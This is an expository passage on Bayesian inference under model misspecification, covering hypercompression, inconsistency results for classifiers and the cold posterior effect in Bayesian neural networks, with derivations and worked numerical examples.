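Large squared errors seem to conflict with a guarantee about log loss. Suppose there is a finite list of models with prior probabilities $\pi_k$ and no free parameters. The averaged probability of the data is a sum, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as each term, so for every model $k$

$$-\ln p(D)\;\le\;-\ln p(D\mid M_k)+\ln\frac{1}{\pi_k}.$$

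The left side is the total log loss of the averaged forecast when it predicts the observations one after another. It can exceed the best model's total by at most a constant, whatever the source of the data. Andrew Barron proved a similar result in 1998 for models with parameters. In the regression experiment, the bound on the excess grows only like $3\ln n$, which is about 14 after 100 points.

For a single member of the family with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and expected squared error $R$, the expected log loss is

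$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{R}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Among members of the family with the same $\sigma^2$, a lower log loss means a lower squared error, and the least-wrong parameter has the lowest possible value of both. The formula behind this doesn't apply to an average of members, which is usually not a member itself. For example, an average of two normal distributions can have two peaks. An average can therefore have a good log loss without a good squared error.

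Suppose half the points are easy and the other half have mean 0 and noise variance 2. The best single member forecasts 0 everywhere with variance 1. Now suppose the posterior contains members that all assume a variance of 0.2. They all forecast 0 at easy points, but at noisy points their forecasts vary across members with variance 0.7 and are centred 1 away from the true mean. Their average therefore has a variance of 0.2 at easy points and 0.9 at noisy ones.

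| Forecast | Log loss, easy points | Log loss, noisy points | Log loss, all | Squared error, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 0.919 | 1.919 | 1.419 | 1.00 |
| Members of the posterior, mean loss | 0.114 | 9.364 | 4.739 | 1.85 |
| Average of those members | 0.114 | 2.533 | 1.324 | 1.50 |

Each member predicts very poorly on its own. It assumes very little noise and follows the wrong curve, so it is badly overconfident at noisy points. But the members' predictions differ at those points, so their average is wide there and narrow at the easy points. No single member can do this, because each assumes the same noise everywhere. The average therefore has a lower log loss than the best member, although its squared error is 50% higher.

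Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, found this pattern in the polynomial example with 50 data points. The forecast's variance was much smaller than the least-wrong variance at the easy input and only slightly smaller elsewhere, where its mean was wrong. Its log loss improved more at the easy points than it worsened at the others.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. A forecast with lower total log loss can be used to encode the data in fewer bits, and here the average would compress the data more than the best member could.

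If the family and prior are correct, the average is almost certain not to beat the best member by a wide margin. When the data come from a member drawn from the prior, the ratio of the averaged probability of the data to that member's probability has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds $e^K$ with probability at most $e^{-K}$. In one run of the regression experiment, the average was ahead of the best member by more than 30 units of total log loss after about 90 points. The chance of such a lead under a correct model is less than one in ten trillion. An analyst with real data does not know the best member and cannot make this comparison directly, but it shows how far the data were from what the model and prior predict. The lead stopped growing at about 100 points, when the posterior began to recover.

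Hypercompression requires what Grünwald and van Ommen call bad misspecification, where some mixture of the family's members is closer to the data-generating distribution than any single member is. The two equally wrong coins are a simple case, since an even mixture of them matches a fair coin exactly. Adding the values in between solved the problem for the coins, but in regression the family would have to include every mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

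Whether Bayesian averaging has failed therefore depends on the loss. Van Ommen concludes that someone who cares only about log loss should simply use the ordinary posterior predictive. While hypercompression lasts, that forecast beats every single model in the family. Someone who wants a point forecast, the right covariates or a realistic estimate of the average squared error gets poor answers from the same posterior. Judged by squared error, the posterior overfits, since discarding the easy points or simply using the least-wrong parameter would give better forecasts. (SafeBayes, the remedy Grünwald and van Ommen propose, lowers $\lambda$ and scores the members one at a time, so a good average of bad members cannot hide the problem.)

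### A proof for classification

The regression results come from simulation, but Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that a posterior over classifiers can keep overfitting no matter how much data arrive.

Their construction has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Suppose the good classifier is wrong on 20% of cases. Every bad classifier is right on the same 30% of cases, which are easy. The other 70% are hard, and each bad classifier guesses on them by flipping its own fair coin, so it is wrong on 35% of all cases. The analyst assumes that a classifier's chance of being wrong is the same on every case, but the bad classifiers are wrong only on hard ones.

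After $m$ cases, a given bad classifier has guessed all the hard ones correctly with probability $2^{-0.7m}$, so one of the first $2^{0.7m}$ or so in the list probably has a perfect record. If the prior probability of the $k$th classifier falls roughly like $1/k$, this lucky classifier has a prior probability of about $2^{-0.7m}$. The good classifier has a much higher prior probability, but it has been wrong on a fifth of the cases, which reduces its likelihood to about $2^{-0.722m}$. The lucky classifier therefore has the higher posterior probability, by a factor that grows like $2^{0.022m}$. It will soon make a mistake on new cases, but by then another classifier further down the list has a perfect record.

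The full Bayesian average also fails. To prove this, Grünwald and Langford made the bad classifiers wrong slightly more than half the time on hard cases, so that averaging their guesses does not help. The average still has an error rate of about 35%, against 20% for the good classifier.

The guarantee on total log loss also limits the number of mistakes, but only loosely. Whenever the averaged forecast picks the wrong class, it gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of log loss. If the best classifier is wrong on 5% of cases, the Bayesian average is wrong on at most about 29% in the long run. The proof does not show that an error rate that high can occur.

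The result depends on several conditions:

- The list of classifiers must be infinite. With a finite list, the posterior eventually finds the good one.
- The prior must fall slowly along the list. If it falls like $1/k^2$ instead of $1/k$, the possible gap between the good and the bad classifiers is much smaller.
- The assumption about errors must be wrong. If the good classifier's errors really were equally likely on every case, the posterior would concentrate on it.

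The prior need not be unfavourable to the good classifier. It can give that classifier any probability below 1, and the theorem still holds.

Adding every mixture to the family would make the posterior converge, but not necessarily to a good classifier, because the mixture with the lowest KL divergence can have a higher error rate than the best classifier on the original list. On the same problem, the error rate of a non-Bayesian method approaches that of the good classifier as data accumulate. This method picks the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for low prior probability.

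Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that their proof covers only classifiers that output a class. Bayesian statisticians have mostly applied this way of turning classifiers into probability models to classifiers with numerical outputs, such as neural networks. For decision trees, which do output a class, they usually give each branch its own error rate, which avoids the misspecification but makes the model family much larger. It was an open question whether the proof extends to numerical outputs.

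Grünwald and van Ommen say they have not proved the same result for regression. In their simulations, Bayesian averaging recovers with 50 or 100 covariates, and no simulation can include infinitely many. They infer that it would never recover with infinitely many because recovery slows as the maximum number of covariates increases. They also show that their model violates one of the weakest known conditions that guarantee a posterior converges when the model is misspecified. This is consistent with their conclusion, but a posterior can converge without meeting the condition.

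De Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen show the same overfitting in *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, using sine and cosine curves instead of polynomials and a larger noise variance. Half the points again lie at exactly (0, 0), which is rare in real data, and Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen". They cite later work by de Heide that found several real datasets on which SafeBayes clearly outperformed the ordinary posterior. We would expect a smaller $\lambda$ to do better if averaging had overfitted those data, but the improvement does not establish that hypercompression was the cause.

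## When does a misspecified posterior underfit?

The posteriors in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions overfitted, so lowering $\lambda$ below 1 improved them. But in Bayesian neural networks, researchers have mostly found that forecasts improve when $\lambda$ is well above 1. This is called the cold posterior effect, and it is the best-studied case of a posterior that seems to underfit.

### The effect and the puzzle

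Ordinary training searches for one good setting of a network's weights, while the Bayesian approach draws many settings from the posterior and averages their predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network classified 92.2% of the test images correctly, and the Bayesian average, with a standard normal prior on every weight, classified 88.2% correctly.

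Raising $\lambda$ above 10 markedly improved both accuracy and log loss. Even at $\lambda=10{,}000$, the average did better than both the average at $\lambda=1$ and the ordinary network. In a second test, which used a different network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the best $\lambda$ was between about 5 and 100.

Setting $\lambda=10$ amounts to counting every image ten times, as the clerk's analyst counted every toss five times. If the family and the prior are correct, this should make forecasts worse on average. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this by generating data from small networks drawn from the prior, for which $\lambda=1$ gave the best forecasts. On real data, therefore, the prior, the likelihood or the computation had to be wrong.

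Inaccurate computation could have explained why the posterior at $\lambda=1$ predicted worse than a cold posterior, because nobody can calculate the posterior of a large network exactly. Wenzel and colleagues used a sampler that moves through the space of weights in small noisy steps. On small networks it agreed closely with a slower, more exact method. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 27 sampled networks, which gave a log loss of 0.358 at $\lambda=1$. Extrapolating to infinitely many networks lowered the loss only to 0.341, still worse than that of a cold posterior. They concluded that the sampler was accurate enough.

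The prior looked worse because a network drawn from it typically assigned the same few classes to every image, but changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

Earlier papers had also used $\lambda$ above 1, in two cases by accident. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that predicted well at $\lambda=1$.

### Why better cold forecasts imply underfitting

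A cold posterior effect implies underfitting because the training loss always falls as $\lambda$ rises. Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa proved this. The tempered posterior is $e^{\lambda\ell(\theta)}p(\theta)/Z(\lambda)$, where $\ell(\theta)=\ln p(D\mid\theta)$ is the log-likelihood of the training data and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the posterior integrate to one.

Let $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ be the average over this posterior, and let $f(\theta)$ be any quantity that does not itself depend on $\lambda$. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor $\ell$, and differentiating $Z$ subtracts the average of $\ell$, so

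$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f\ell]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f,\ell).$$

The total training loss is the case $f=-\ell$:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[-\ell]=-\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(\ell)\le 0.$$

The training loss per observation falls at this rate divided by $n$. The loss stays constant only if all parameter values to which the posterior gives weight fit the data equally well. Suppose a coin has landed heads once and the prior on its probability of heads, $\theta$, is flat. The tempered posterior density is then $(\lambda+1)\theta^\lambda$ and the training loss is $1/(\lambda+1)$. At $\lambda=1$ the loss is 0.5 and its slope is −0.25, which is minus the variance of $\ln\theta$ under the density $2\theta$.

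The covariance formula also gives the slope of the test loss. Take $f=p(\tilde y\mid\theta)$, the probability a member gives to a new observation. The logarithm of the averaged forecast then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}_\lambda[p(\tilde y\mid\theta)]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda\big(p(\tilde y\mid\theta),\ell\big)}{\mathbb{E}_\lambda[p(\tilde y\mid\theta)]}=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell\mid\tilde y]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell],$$

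where $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\,\cdot\mid\tilde y]$ is the average over the posterior after one more update, on $\tilde y$. The last step works because multiplying each member's weight by $p(\tilde y\mid\theta)$ and rescaling is Bayes' rule. Averaging over new observations from the data-generating distribution gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}(\text{test loss})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[-\ell\mid\tilde y]}_{\text{training loss after one more observation}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\lambda[-\ell]}_{\text{training loss now}}.$$

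Raising $\lambda$ slightly above 1 therefore helps if one more observation would, on average, make the posterior fit the old data better. The slope of the loss at $\lambda=1$ is zero exactly when the extra observation would not change that fit on average. This is Zhang's condition for the ordinary posterior to be optimal, although a zero slope could in principle also mark a peak.

In the coin example, a second head would lower the training loss on the first toss from 1/2 to 1/3, and a tail would raise it to 5/6. If the coin's chance of heads is $\pi$, the expected loss on the first toss after seeing the second is $5/6-\pi/2$. This equals 1/2 when $\pi=2/3$, the posterior predictive probability of heads. When $\pi=0.9$, the expected loss falls to 0.383, so a cold posterior does better, and the best $\lambda$ is 8. For a fair coin it rises to 0.583, so a warm posterior does better.

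The 2/3 has a general explanation. If new observations follow the posterior predictive, the updated posteriors average to the current one, so the slope at $\lambda=1$ is zero. With a correct family and prior, the slope then averages zero over data sets. A slope that stays negative across data sets therefore indicates misspecification.

### How much the argument proves

Much of this follows from the definition of underfitting. Because the training loss always falls as $\lambda$ rises, saying that a cold posterior predicts better is equivalent to saying that the ordinary posterior underfits compared with a colder one. The theorem does not identify the cause, but it rules out the explanation that a cold posterior helps a flexible network by stopping it from following its training data too closely.

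A posterior can also underfit with almost no cold posterior effect, as the straight line fitted to a curve did.

Zhang and colleagues define the effect by the slope at $\lambda=1$, and they acknowledge that this misses cases where the loss improves only at some larger $\lambda$. The definition could easily be extended to cover those cases, because the training loss keeps falling as $\lambda$ increases. But the same posterior could then count as both underfitting and overfitting, if forecasts improved at both larger and smaller $\lambda$.

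The choice of training loss matters more. The theorem applies to the members' average loss on the training data, but the loss of their averaged forecast can move the other way. For the two wrong coins after 55 heads in 100 tosses, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowers the members' average training loss but raises the averaged forecast's loss on the same tosses from 0.693 to 0.847.

The argument also covers only tempering of the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues raised the prior to the power $\lambda$ as well, which is called full tempering, and the training loss then changes at the rate

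$$-\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(\ell)-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda\big(\ell,\ln p(\theta)\big).$$

If the prior gives low probability to the parameters that fit the data well, the covariance is negative and the training loss can rise. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, the prior on that chance is equivalent to a flat prior plus four earlier tails, and the first toss lands heads.

| Posterior | Forecast of heads | Training loss | Test loss |
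|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\lambda=1$ | 0.286 | 1.450 | 0.520 |
| Likelihood only, $\lambda=2$ | 0.375 | 1.093 | 0.572 |
| Likelihood and prior, $\lambda=2$ | 0.250 | 1.520 | 0.507 |

The fully tempered cold posterior has a lower test loss here than the ordinary posterior but a higher training loss, so the ordinary posterior overfits. Wenzel's results alone therefore don't establish that their networks underfitted.

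### Narrow priors and small networks

Zhang and colleagues tempered only the likelihood. They trained two networks on images of handwritten digits, one with 107,786 weights and one with 545,546. Under a narrow prior of scale 0.0005, which made the small network underfit, raising $\lambda$ helped a great deal. It helped considerably less under a prior of scale 1. It also helped less under the narrow prior when they sharpened the likelihood by doubling the network's raw scores before converting them into probabilities.

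The effect was much weaker in the larger network than in the small one. The paper reports similar results for images of clothing, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with networks of about 11 and 23 million weights.

These results match the theory and show that a prior can cause the effect by constraining a network too tightly. They are poor evidence that the priors people actually use do so, because the prior tested was two thousand times narrower than the standard one.

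Network size is a harder problem for the argument, because Wenzel and colleagues found the opposite trend. When they trained networks of various depths and widths on CIFAR-10, the best $\lambda$ was larger for bigger networks. Zhang and colleagues reply that full tempering does not have to improve the training fit, so a bigger network need not show a weaker effect. The coin example supports the mathematics of this reply, but it is still unclear whether the reply explains the difference, because Zhang and colleagues did not rerun Wenzel's networks with only the likelihood tempered.

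The prior is another possible explanation. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the standard normal prior has unintended effects that grow with network size. Full tempering also narrows that prior, because a normal density with variance $s^2$ raised to the power $\lambda$ is a normal density with variance $s^2/\lambda$, and larger networks might gain more from the narrowing. Kapoor and colleagues found that tempering the likelihood alone reproduces the cold posterior effect, so full tempering does not create the effect, though it may still change how the effect varies with size.

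### Labels with too little noise

The leading explanation is that the model expects noisier labels than the data sets contain. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Laurence Aitchison, 2020; not the John Aitchison of the 1975 theorem) traces this to how people build the data sets. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told to leave out doubtful images, and the data set's creator then checked every label himself.

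Aitchison modelled this with $S$ people who label each image independently. An image enters the data set only if all of them agree. If the model gives label $y$ the probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for one labeller, the probability that all $S$ choose it is

$$p(y\mid x,\theta)^S.$$

The data set records one label where there were $S$, so an analyst who counts it once uses too little of the evidence. The clerk's analyst made the reverse mistake. Setting $\lambda=S$ corrects the count. Suppose three labellers independently label a blurry picture, each calling it a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, and the picture is accepted only if all three agree. They all say cat 72.9% of the time and all say dog 0.1% of the time, so 99.9% of accepted pictures of this kind are labelled "cat".

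The correction is approximate, because a full model would also include the rejected images, which nobody kept, and because the test images went through the same selection as the training images. In Aitchison's simulations, $\lambda=1$ was best when he used the correct likelihood with the rejected cases included. When he fitted curated data in the usual way, the best $\lambda$ rose roughly in proportion to $S$.

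He then ran three tests on real images:

- About 50 people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained one network on all of those labels and another on the single official labels. The cold posterior effect was very large with single labels and far smaller with 50.
- He replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the noise increased, the effect disappeared and then reversed.
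- He compared galaxy images on which volunteers agreed most with a random sample from the same collection. Tempering changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated images and by about 20% on the random ones.

The first test is not decisive, because fifty labels per image make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which, as Aitchison says, is nearly what tempering does. A likelihood that much stronger would relieve underfitting from almost any cause, including a bad prior. The noise test is better evidence, because it changes the reliability of the labels without changing their number. The galaxy test compares real curated and uncurated data, but the images that volunteers agree on are also easier to classify. Some effect also remained on the random sample, and Aitchison expects other causes to contribute.

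*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) objects that real data sets often include images despite some disagreement between labellers. This looser rule rejects fewer hard images than the one in Aitchison's model, so its effect should be weaker.

Kapoor and colleagues describe the mismatch without any labellers. Suppose the class probabilities for a training image have a flat prior, as the coin's chance of heads did. After one label, the average probability of that label is $2/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is the familiar 2/3, but with a hundred classes it is only 2%. Tempering changes it to

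$$\frac{1+\lambda}{C+\lambda},$$

which is 50.5% for $C=100$ and $\lambda=100$. These figures are only an illustration, because a network's prior is on its weights, and researchers have a very limited understanding of the prior on class probabilities that it implies.

The calculation also suggests that the prior is as misspecified as the likelihood, although the problem is usually described as a wrong likelihood. The model family does allow for clean labels, because a network can give a label a probability close to 1. But a flat prior makes such confident forecasts improbable, and one label per image is only weak evidence against that prior.

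### Altered copies of the data

A second likely cause is data augmentation. When people train image networks, they usually show the network randomly flipped or shifted copies of each image. Kapoor and colleagues worked out what this does to a sampler that sees one random copy at a time. If there are $K$ possible copies $t_1(x),\dots,t_K(x)$ of an image $x$ with label $y$, the image contributes on average

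$$\prod_{j=1}^{K}p\big(y\mid t_j(x),\theta\big)^{1/K}$$

to the likelihood. If the network's forecasts for the copies had nothing to do with one another, the original image would count for only $1/K$ of its normal weight, and $\lambda=K$ would restore it. If the forecasts were identical, the image would keep its full weight and $\lambda$ could stay at 1. Real networks lie somewhere between.

Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which Pavel Izmailov's team sampled the posterior with a more exact method and found no cold posterior effect in any of Wenzel's cases once augmentation was off. Wenzel and colleagues had also tested a CIFAR-10 network without augmentation. Its accuracy was 87.8% at $\lambda\approx52$ and 87.1% at $\lambda=1$, and the log losses were practically equal (0.393 and 0.392). But Wenzel and colleagues had found a clear effect on the film reviews without augmentation, so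 the two studies disagree there.

Augmentation has to be informative to produce the effect. Zhang and colleagues found a cold posterior effect with standard augmentation on the digits, but when they instead scrambled the pixels of the training images with one fixed permutation, a larger $\lambda$ increased the members' average test loss. They argue that realistic copies resemble future images, so members that fit the copies well also tend to predict well, and fitting the copies closely improves the posterior more.

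Curation and augmentation can both contribute to the effect in the same network, since under each the likelihood gives an image too little weight. Neither explanation is conclusive, and attempts to remove the effect with better priors and likelihoods have had mixed results.

### Recent cases

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats the cold posterior effect as a possible sign that the Bayesian model itself is misspecified. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. The programs used Bayesian networks to estimate the value of each action in simplified Atari games, and they played better the colder the posterior was. Large-sample results such as McLatchie's do not rule this out, because a program that has just started to learn has little data. But this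 finding does not show that the ordinary posterior underfitted, because better play is not the same as lower log loss and the method tempered the prior too.

*Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (Farris, 2026) gives an example from materials science. Farris used four sets of laboratory measurements to fit an equation of state for platinum, which relates properties such as pressure, volume and temperature. The model had no neural network and only eight unknowns, four physical and four for the noise. Farris chose a posterior temperature of 0.24, which corresponds to $\lambda\approx4.2$ applied to both the likelihood and the prior. In plots of how much platinum expands when heated, curves from the ordinary posterior clearly missed the data, and curves from the cold posterior followed them better.

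This is a plausible example of underfitting, but Farris judged it from the data used for the fit and did not test the forecasts on new measurements. He chose the temperature by finding the peak of the Fisher information, here $\lambda^4$ times the variance of $\ln[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)]$ across the posterior. If a posterior is close to normal, that variance falls like $1/\lambda^2$, so the Fisher information grows like $\lambda^2$ and has no peak. The peak at 4.2 must therefore come from a departure from normality or from the simulation's limited resolution, and neither measures forecasting accuracy. The cold posterior's one-standard-deviation bands also still contained more than the expected 68% of the measurements. Farris attributes this partly to the assumption, which tempering left in place, that the noise is normal and grows in proportion to the measured value.

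## Why can reducing misspecification leave the errors in place?

If misspecification causes the cold posterior effect, making the model less misspecified should remove it. When researchers tried this on Bayesian neural networks, some changes removed the effect, others left it in place, and one made it slightly stronger.

### The argument that it is not enough

Zhang argues that attending to misspecification alone cannot explain or cure the effect. The argument has three premises:

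- If the prior and the model family are right and the computation is accurate, the ordinary posterior gives the best forecasts. A cold posterior effect therefore means that the prior, the likelihood or both are misspecified.
- A cold posterior effect also means that the ordinary posterior underfits.
- Misspecification can cause overfitting as well as underfitting.

Zhang concludes that "misspecified" is too narrow a diagnosis, and that removing the effect requires addressing both the misspecification and the underfitting.

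The second premise is the theorem about training loss, and the regressions with too much or too little assumed noise establish the third. The first premise holds only on average. For example, a coin drawn from the bag of evenly spread coins may have a 90% chance of landing heads. After one head, the best $\lambda$ for that coin is 8, even though the prior and the family are both right. CIFAR-10 is also a single draw, so a cold posterior effect on that data set alone does not prove that the model is wrong. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though, because Wenzel and colleagues found the effect on film reviews as well as photographs.

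The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. An analyst can remove the effect by raising $\lambda$, without changing the prior or the likelihood. If the prior and likelihood were both exactly right, the underfitting would need no separate treatment, because John Aitchison's theorem implies that no tempering could lower the expected loss. Laurence Aitchison confirmed this in simulations, where $\lambda=1$ gave the best average forecasts when the fitted model was correct.

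This objection refutes the claim for complete repairs but not for partial ones, and with real data a partial repair is usually the best an analyst can do. Jewson agrees that a better specified model would remove many of the problems. He adds that analysts cannot rule out misspecification even in some very complex models, and that a flexible model may be harder to interpret or take too much computation. Kapoor and colleagues consider it unreasonable to require $\lambda=1$ to be best, since no realistic model is perfectly specified.

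### Two errors that cancel

Two errors in one model can offset each other, and correcting one then exposes the other. In the example with four observations, the real noise has variance 1 and $\theta$ comes from a normal distribution with variance 0.25. Suppose the analyst makes both variances ten times too large, assuming a noise variance of $v=10$ and a prior variance of $a=2.5$. The forecast's weight on the average of the observations is

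$$w=\frac{4a}{4a+v}=\frac{10}{10+10}=0.5.$$

This is the correct weight, because $w$ depends only on the ratio of $v$ to $a$.

| Analyst corrects | $v$ | $a$ | $w$ | Squared error, training point | Squared error, new point | Log loss, new point | Better forecasts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 2.18 | $\lambda$ above 1 |
| Noise only | 1 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.754 | 1.209 | 1.51 | $\lambda$ below 1 |
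| Prior only | 10 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.163 | 1.209 | 2.14 | $\lambda$ above 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.48 | $\lambda=1$ |

Correcting the assumed noise puts the data-generating distribution back in the family, but the prior is still too wide to pull the forecast far enough toward the prior mean. If the observations average 1.1, the centre of the forecast moves from the correct 0.55 to 1.0. The forecast now follows random scatter that the exaggerated noise had caused it to discount, and the squared error on new points rises from the ideal 1.125 to 1.209.

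Log loss improves from 2.18 to 1.51 because the stated variance falls from 11.25 to 1.23 and the 95% intervals now have about the right coverage. The correction therefore helps an analyst who needs a full forecast, but one who needs only a best guess was better off without it. The posterior underfitted before the correction, since raising $\lambda$ lowered the log loss, but now it overfits. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.55, although tempering lowers the log loss by only 0.004.

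A partial repair can make log loss worse as well. Suppose again that a clerk writes each toss five times, and that the analyst's prior is equivalent to a flat prior plus four heads and four tails. The correct prior is flat. After $k$ heads in $n$ real tosses, the forecast of heads is

$$\frac{5+5k}{10+5n}=\frac{1+k}{2+n},$$

which is exactly what the correct model would forecast. After one head it is 2/3, with an expected log loss of 0.637. If the analyst corrects only the prior, the forecast becomes 6/7 and the loss rises to 0.751. If the analyst deletes the repeated entries but keeps the prior, the forecast becomes 6/11 and the loss is 0.667. Each correction on its own makes the model less wrong and the forecasts worse.

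Such cancellation can result from tuning. An analyst who tunes a prior until the forecasts look good under a wrong likelihood will tend to choose one that makes up for the likelihood's error. Anyone who later corrects the likelihood should retune the prior.

### Labels and likelihoods

Aitchison blamed the cold posterior effect mainly on the likelihood, which assumes noisier labels than carefully checked data sets contain. The CIFAR-10 test images have very clean labels. When about 50 people labelled each image, all agreed on almost half the images, and at most two dissented on over three-quarters.

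Aitchison added random labels to the data, which removed and then reversed the cold posterior effect. The labels made the data suit the model better without improving the model, and the test loss got worse as the effect faded. Aitchison also took the result as evidence that a bad prior was not the cause, because label noise should make little difference to a fault in the prior over the weights.

Aitchison's experiment is good evidence that the standard model assumes too much label noise, but it doesn't show whether that assumption comes from the likelihood or the prior. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the prior is concentrated around 1/2. The prior alone then makes the posterior underfit, so a cold posterior does better. If every recorded result is replaced with a random face, the recorded chance of heads becomes 1/2, where the prior is centred, and a warm posterior is best.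 Adding noise has removed and reversed a cold posterior effect that came entirely from the prior.

Kapoor and colleagues changed the model instead. For each training image, they put a Dirichlet prior on the list of class probabilities, which is a distribution over such lists with a parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ it is flat, and for small $\alpha$ it favours lists in which one class has nearly all the probability. If the network's own prior on the class probabilities is flat, then after one label the average probability of that label is

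$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+C\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. A smaller $\alpha$ makes this probability higher. The new prior depends on the training images but not on their labels. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is sensible, because people expect clean labels on the images they collected but don't expect every possible image to be easy to classify.

On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation and $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the model's accuracy was roughly constant across values of $\lambda$ and close to its best at $\lambda=1$. The standard model performed best at $\lambda=1{,}000$. This is the clearest case of a repair that removed the effect and kept the predictions good.

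However, $\alpha$ has much the same effect as $\lambda$ did. In the formula above, a given $\alpha$ produces the same average confidence as tempering the standard likelihood with $\lambda=1/\alpha$, so $\alpha=10^{-6}$ corresponds to a $\lambda$ of a million. When Kapoor and colleagues added random labels to CIFAR-10 and to a second image dataset, the best $\alpha$ changed with the amount of noise. The repair therefore works only if the analyst knows roughly how clean the labels are or can find out by trying several values. They also used a normal approximation to the Dirichlet model because it was numerically more stable, so the successful model was not exactly the one they had derived.

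### Priors on the weights

A standard prior draws each weight of a network independently from the same normal distribution. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by examining the weights of ordinary trained networks. In fully connected networks, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, the weights had heavy tails, with very large values more common than under a normal distribution. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, neighbouring weights within a filter were correlated. The researchers then built priors with each of these features and raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power $\lambda$.

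For fully connected networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, heavy-tailed priors improved accuracy and log loss in nearly all cases. They also removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect, which supports the view that the standard prior caused it in these networks. But calibration got worse for the networks trained on digits and better for those trained on clothing. Kapoor and colleagues add that the effect was small to begin with, since tempering under the standard prior had changed accuracy on the clothing images by only about 0.25%.

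In smaller convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect without improving the ordinary posterior. At $\lambda=1$, all the priors forecast about equally well. As $\lambda$ rose, forecasts improved under the normal priors and got worse under the heavy-tailed ones, so the effect disappeared because tempering no longer helped.

The correlated prior had the opposite effect in a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It was the better prior, but it helped most at high $\lambda$, so the gap between the cold posterior and the ordinary one grew. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that these networks tend to overfit when $\lambda$ is very large and that a better prior reduces this overfitting.

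The size of the cold posterior effect is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a model is, because it compares the model's forecasts at two values of $\lambda$, and a repair to the model can improve the forecasts at either value. Fortuin and colleagues could not rule out that a prior they did not try would both improve forecasts and eliminate the effect.

### A valid likelihood for altered images

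Switching off data augmentation often removes the cold posterior effect, and Izmailov's team reported in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) that Bayesian networks at $\lambda=1$ could then beat ordinary training. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* objects that switching off augmentation is not really an option, because networks often predict significantly better with it.

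The usual way of including data augmentation does not define a proper likelihood. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy of a picture and 0.5 on another, and gives "dog" the rest. Averaging the log probabilities over the two copies and exponentiating gives $\sqrt{0.9\times0.5}=0.67$ for cat and $\sqrt{0.1\times0.5}=0.22$ for dog. These add up to 0.89 instead of 1, and the total varies from picture to picture.

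Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, tested whether this flaw causes the cold posterior effect. They rejected counting each augmented copy of a picture as an extra observation, because a person labelled only the original and the copies inherit that label. If every possible rotation counted as new data, there would be infinitely many observations and the prior would have no influence.

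Their models instead combine the copies into a single forecast for the single label. One version averages the network's probabilities over the copies, which in the example gives cat 0.7 and dog 0.3. Another averages the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Both are valid likelihoods, so validity alone does not determine which model is right, and they can disagree strongly. If the scores for two classes are 10 and −10 on one copy and −1 and 1 on the other, averaging the scores gives the first class a probability of 0.9999, while averaging the probabilities gives it 0.56.

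On CIFAR-10, Nabarro and colleagues used eight copies of each image and sampled 300 networks for each setting. They computed the likelihood exactly for a small fixed set of copies and used a close lower bound when they drew random copies each time. The cold posterior effect was slight without augmentation and clear with the usual augmentation method. It persisted under every valid likelihood except the one that averaged scores over a fixed set of copies, but that model made by far the worst predictions of all their approaches. Averaging probabilities over random copies at $\lambda=1{,}000$ gave the best predictions.

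An invalid likelihood is therefore not the whole cause, at least for this network and data set. Nabarro and colleagues argue that augmentation improves predictions so much that the right model probably includes it, and that the effect may disappear without augmentation only because the model is then wrong. They suspect that the careful selection of images or a bad prior causes the effect.

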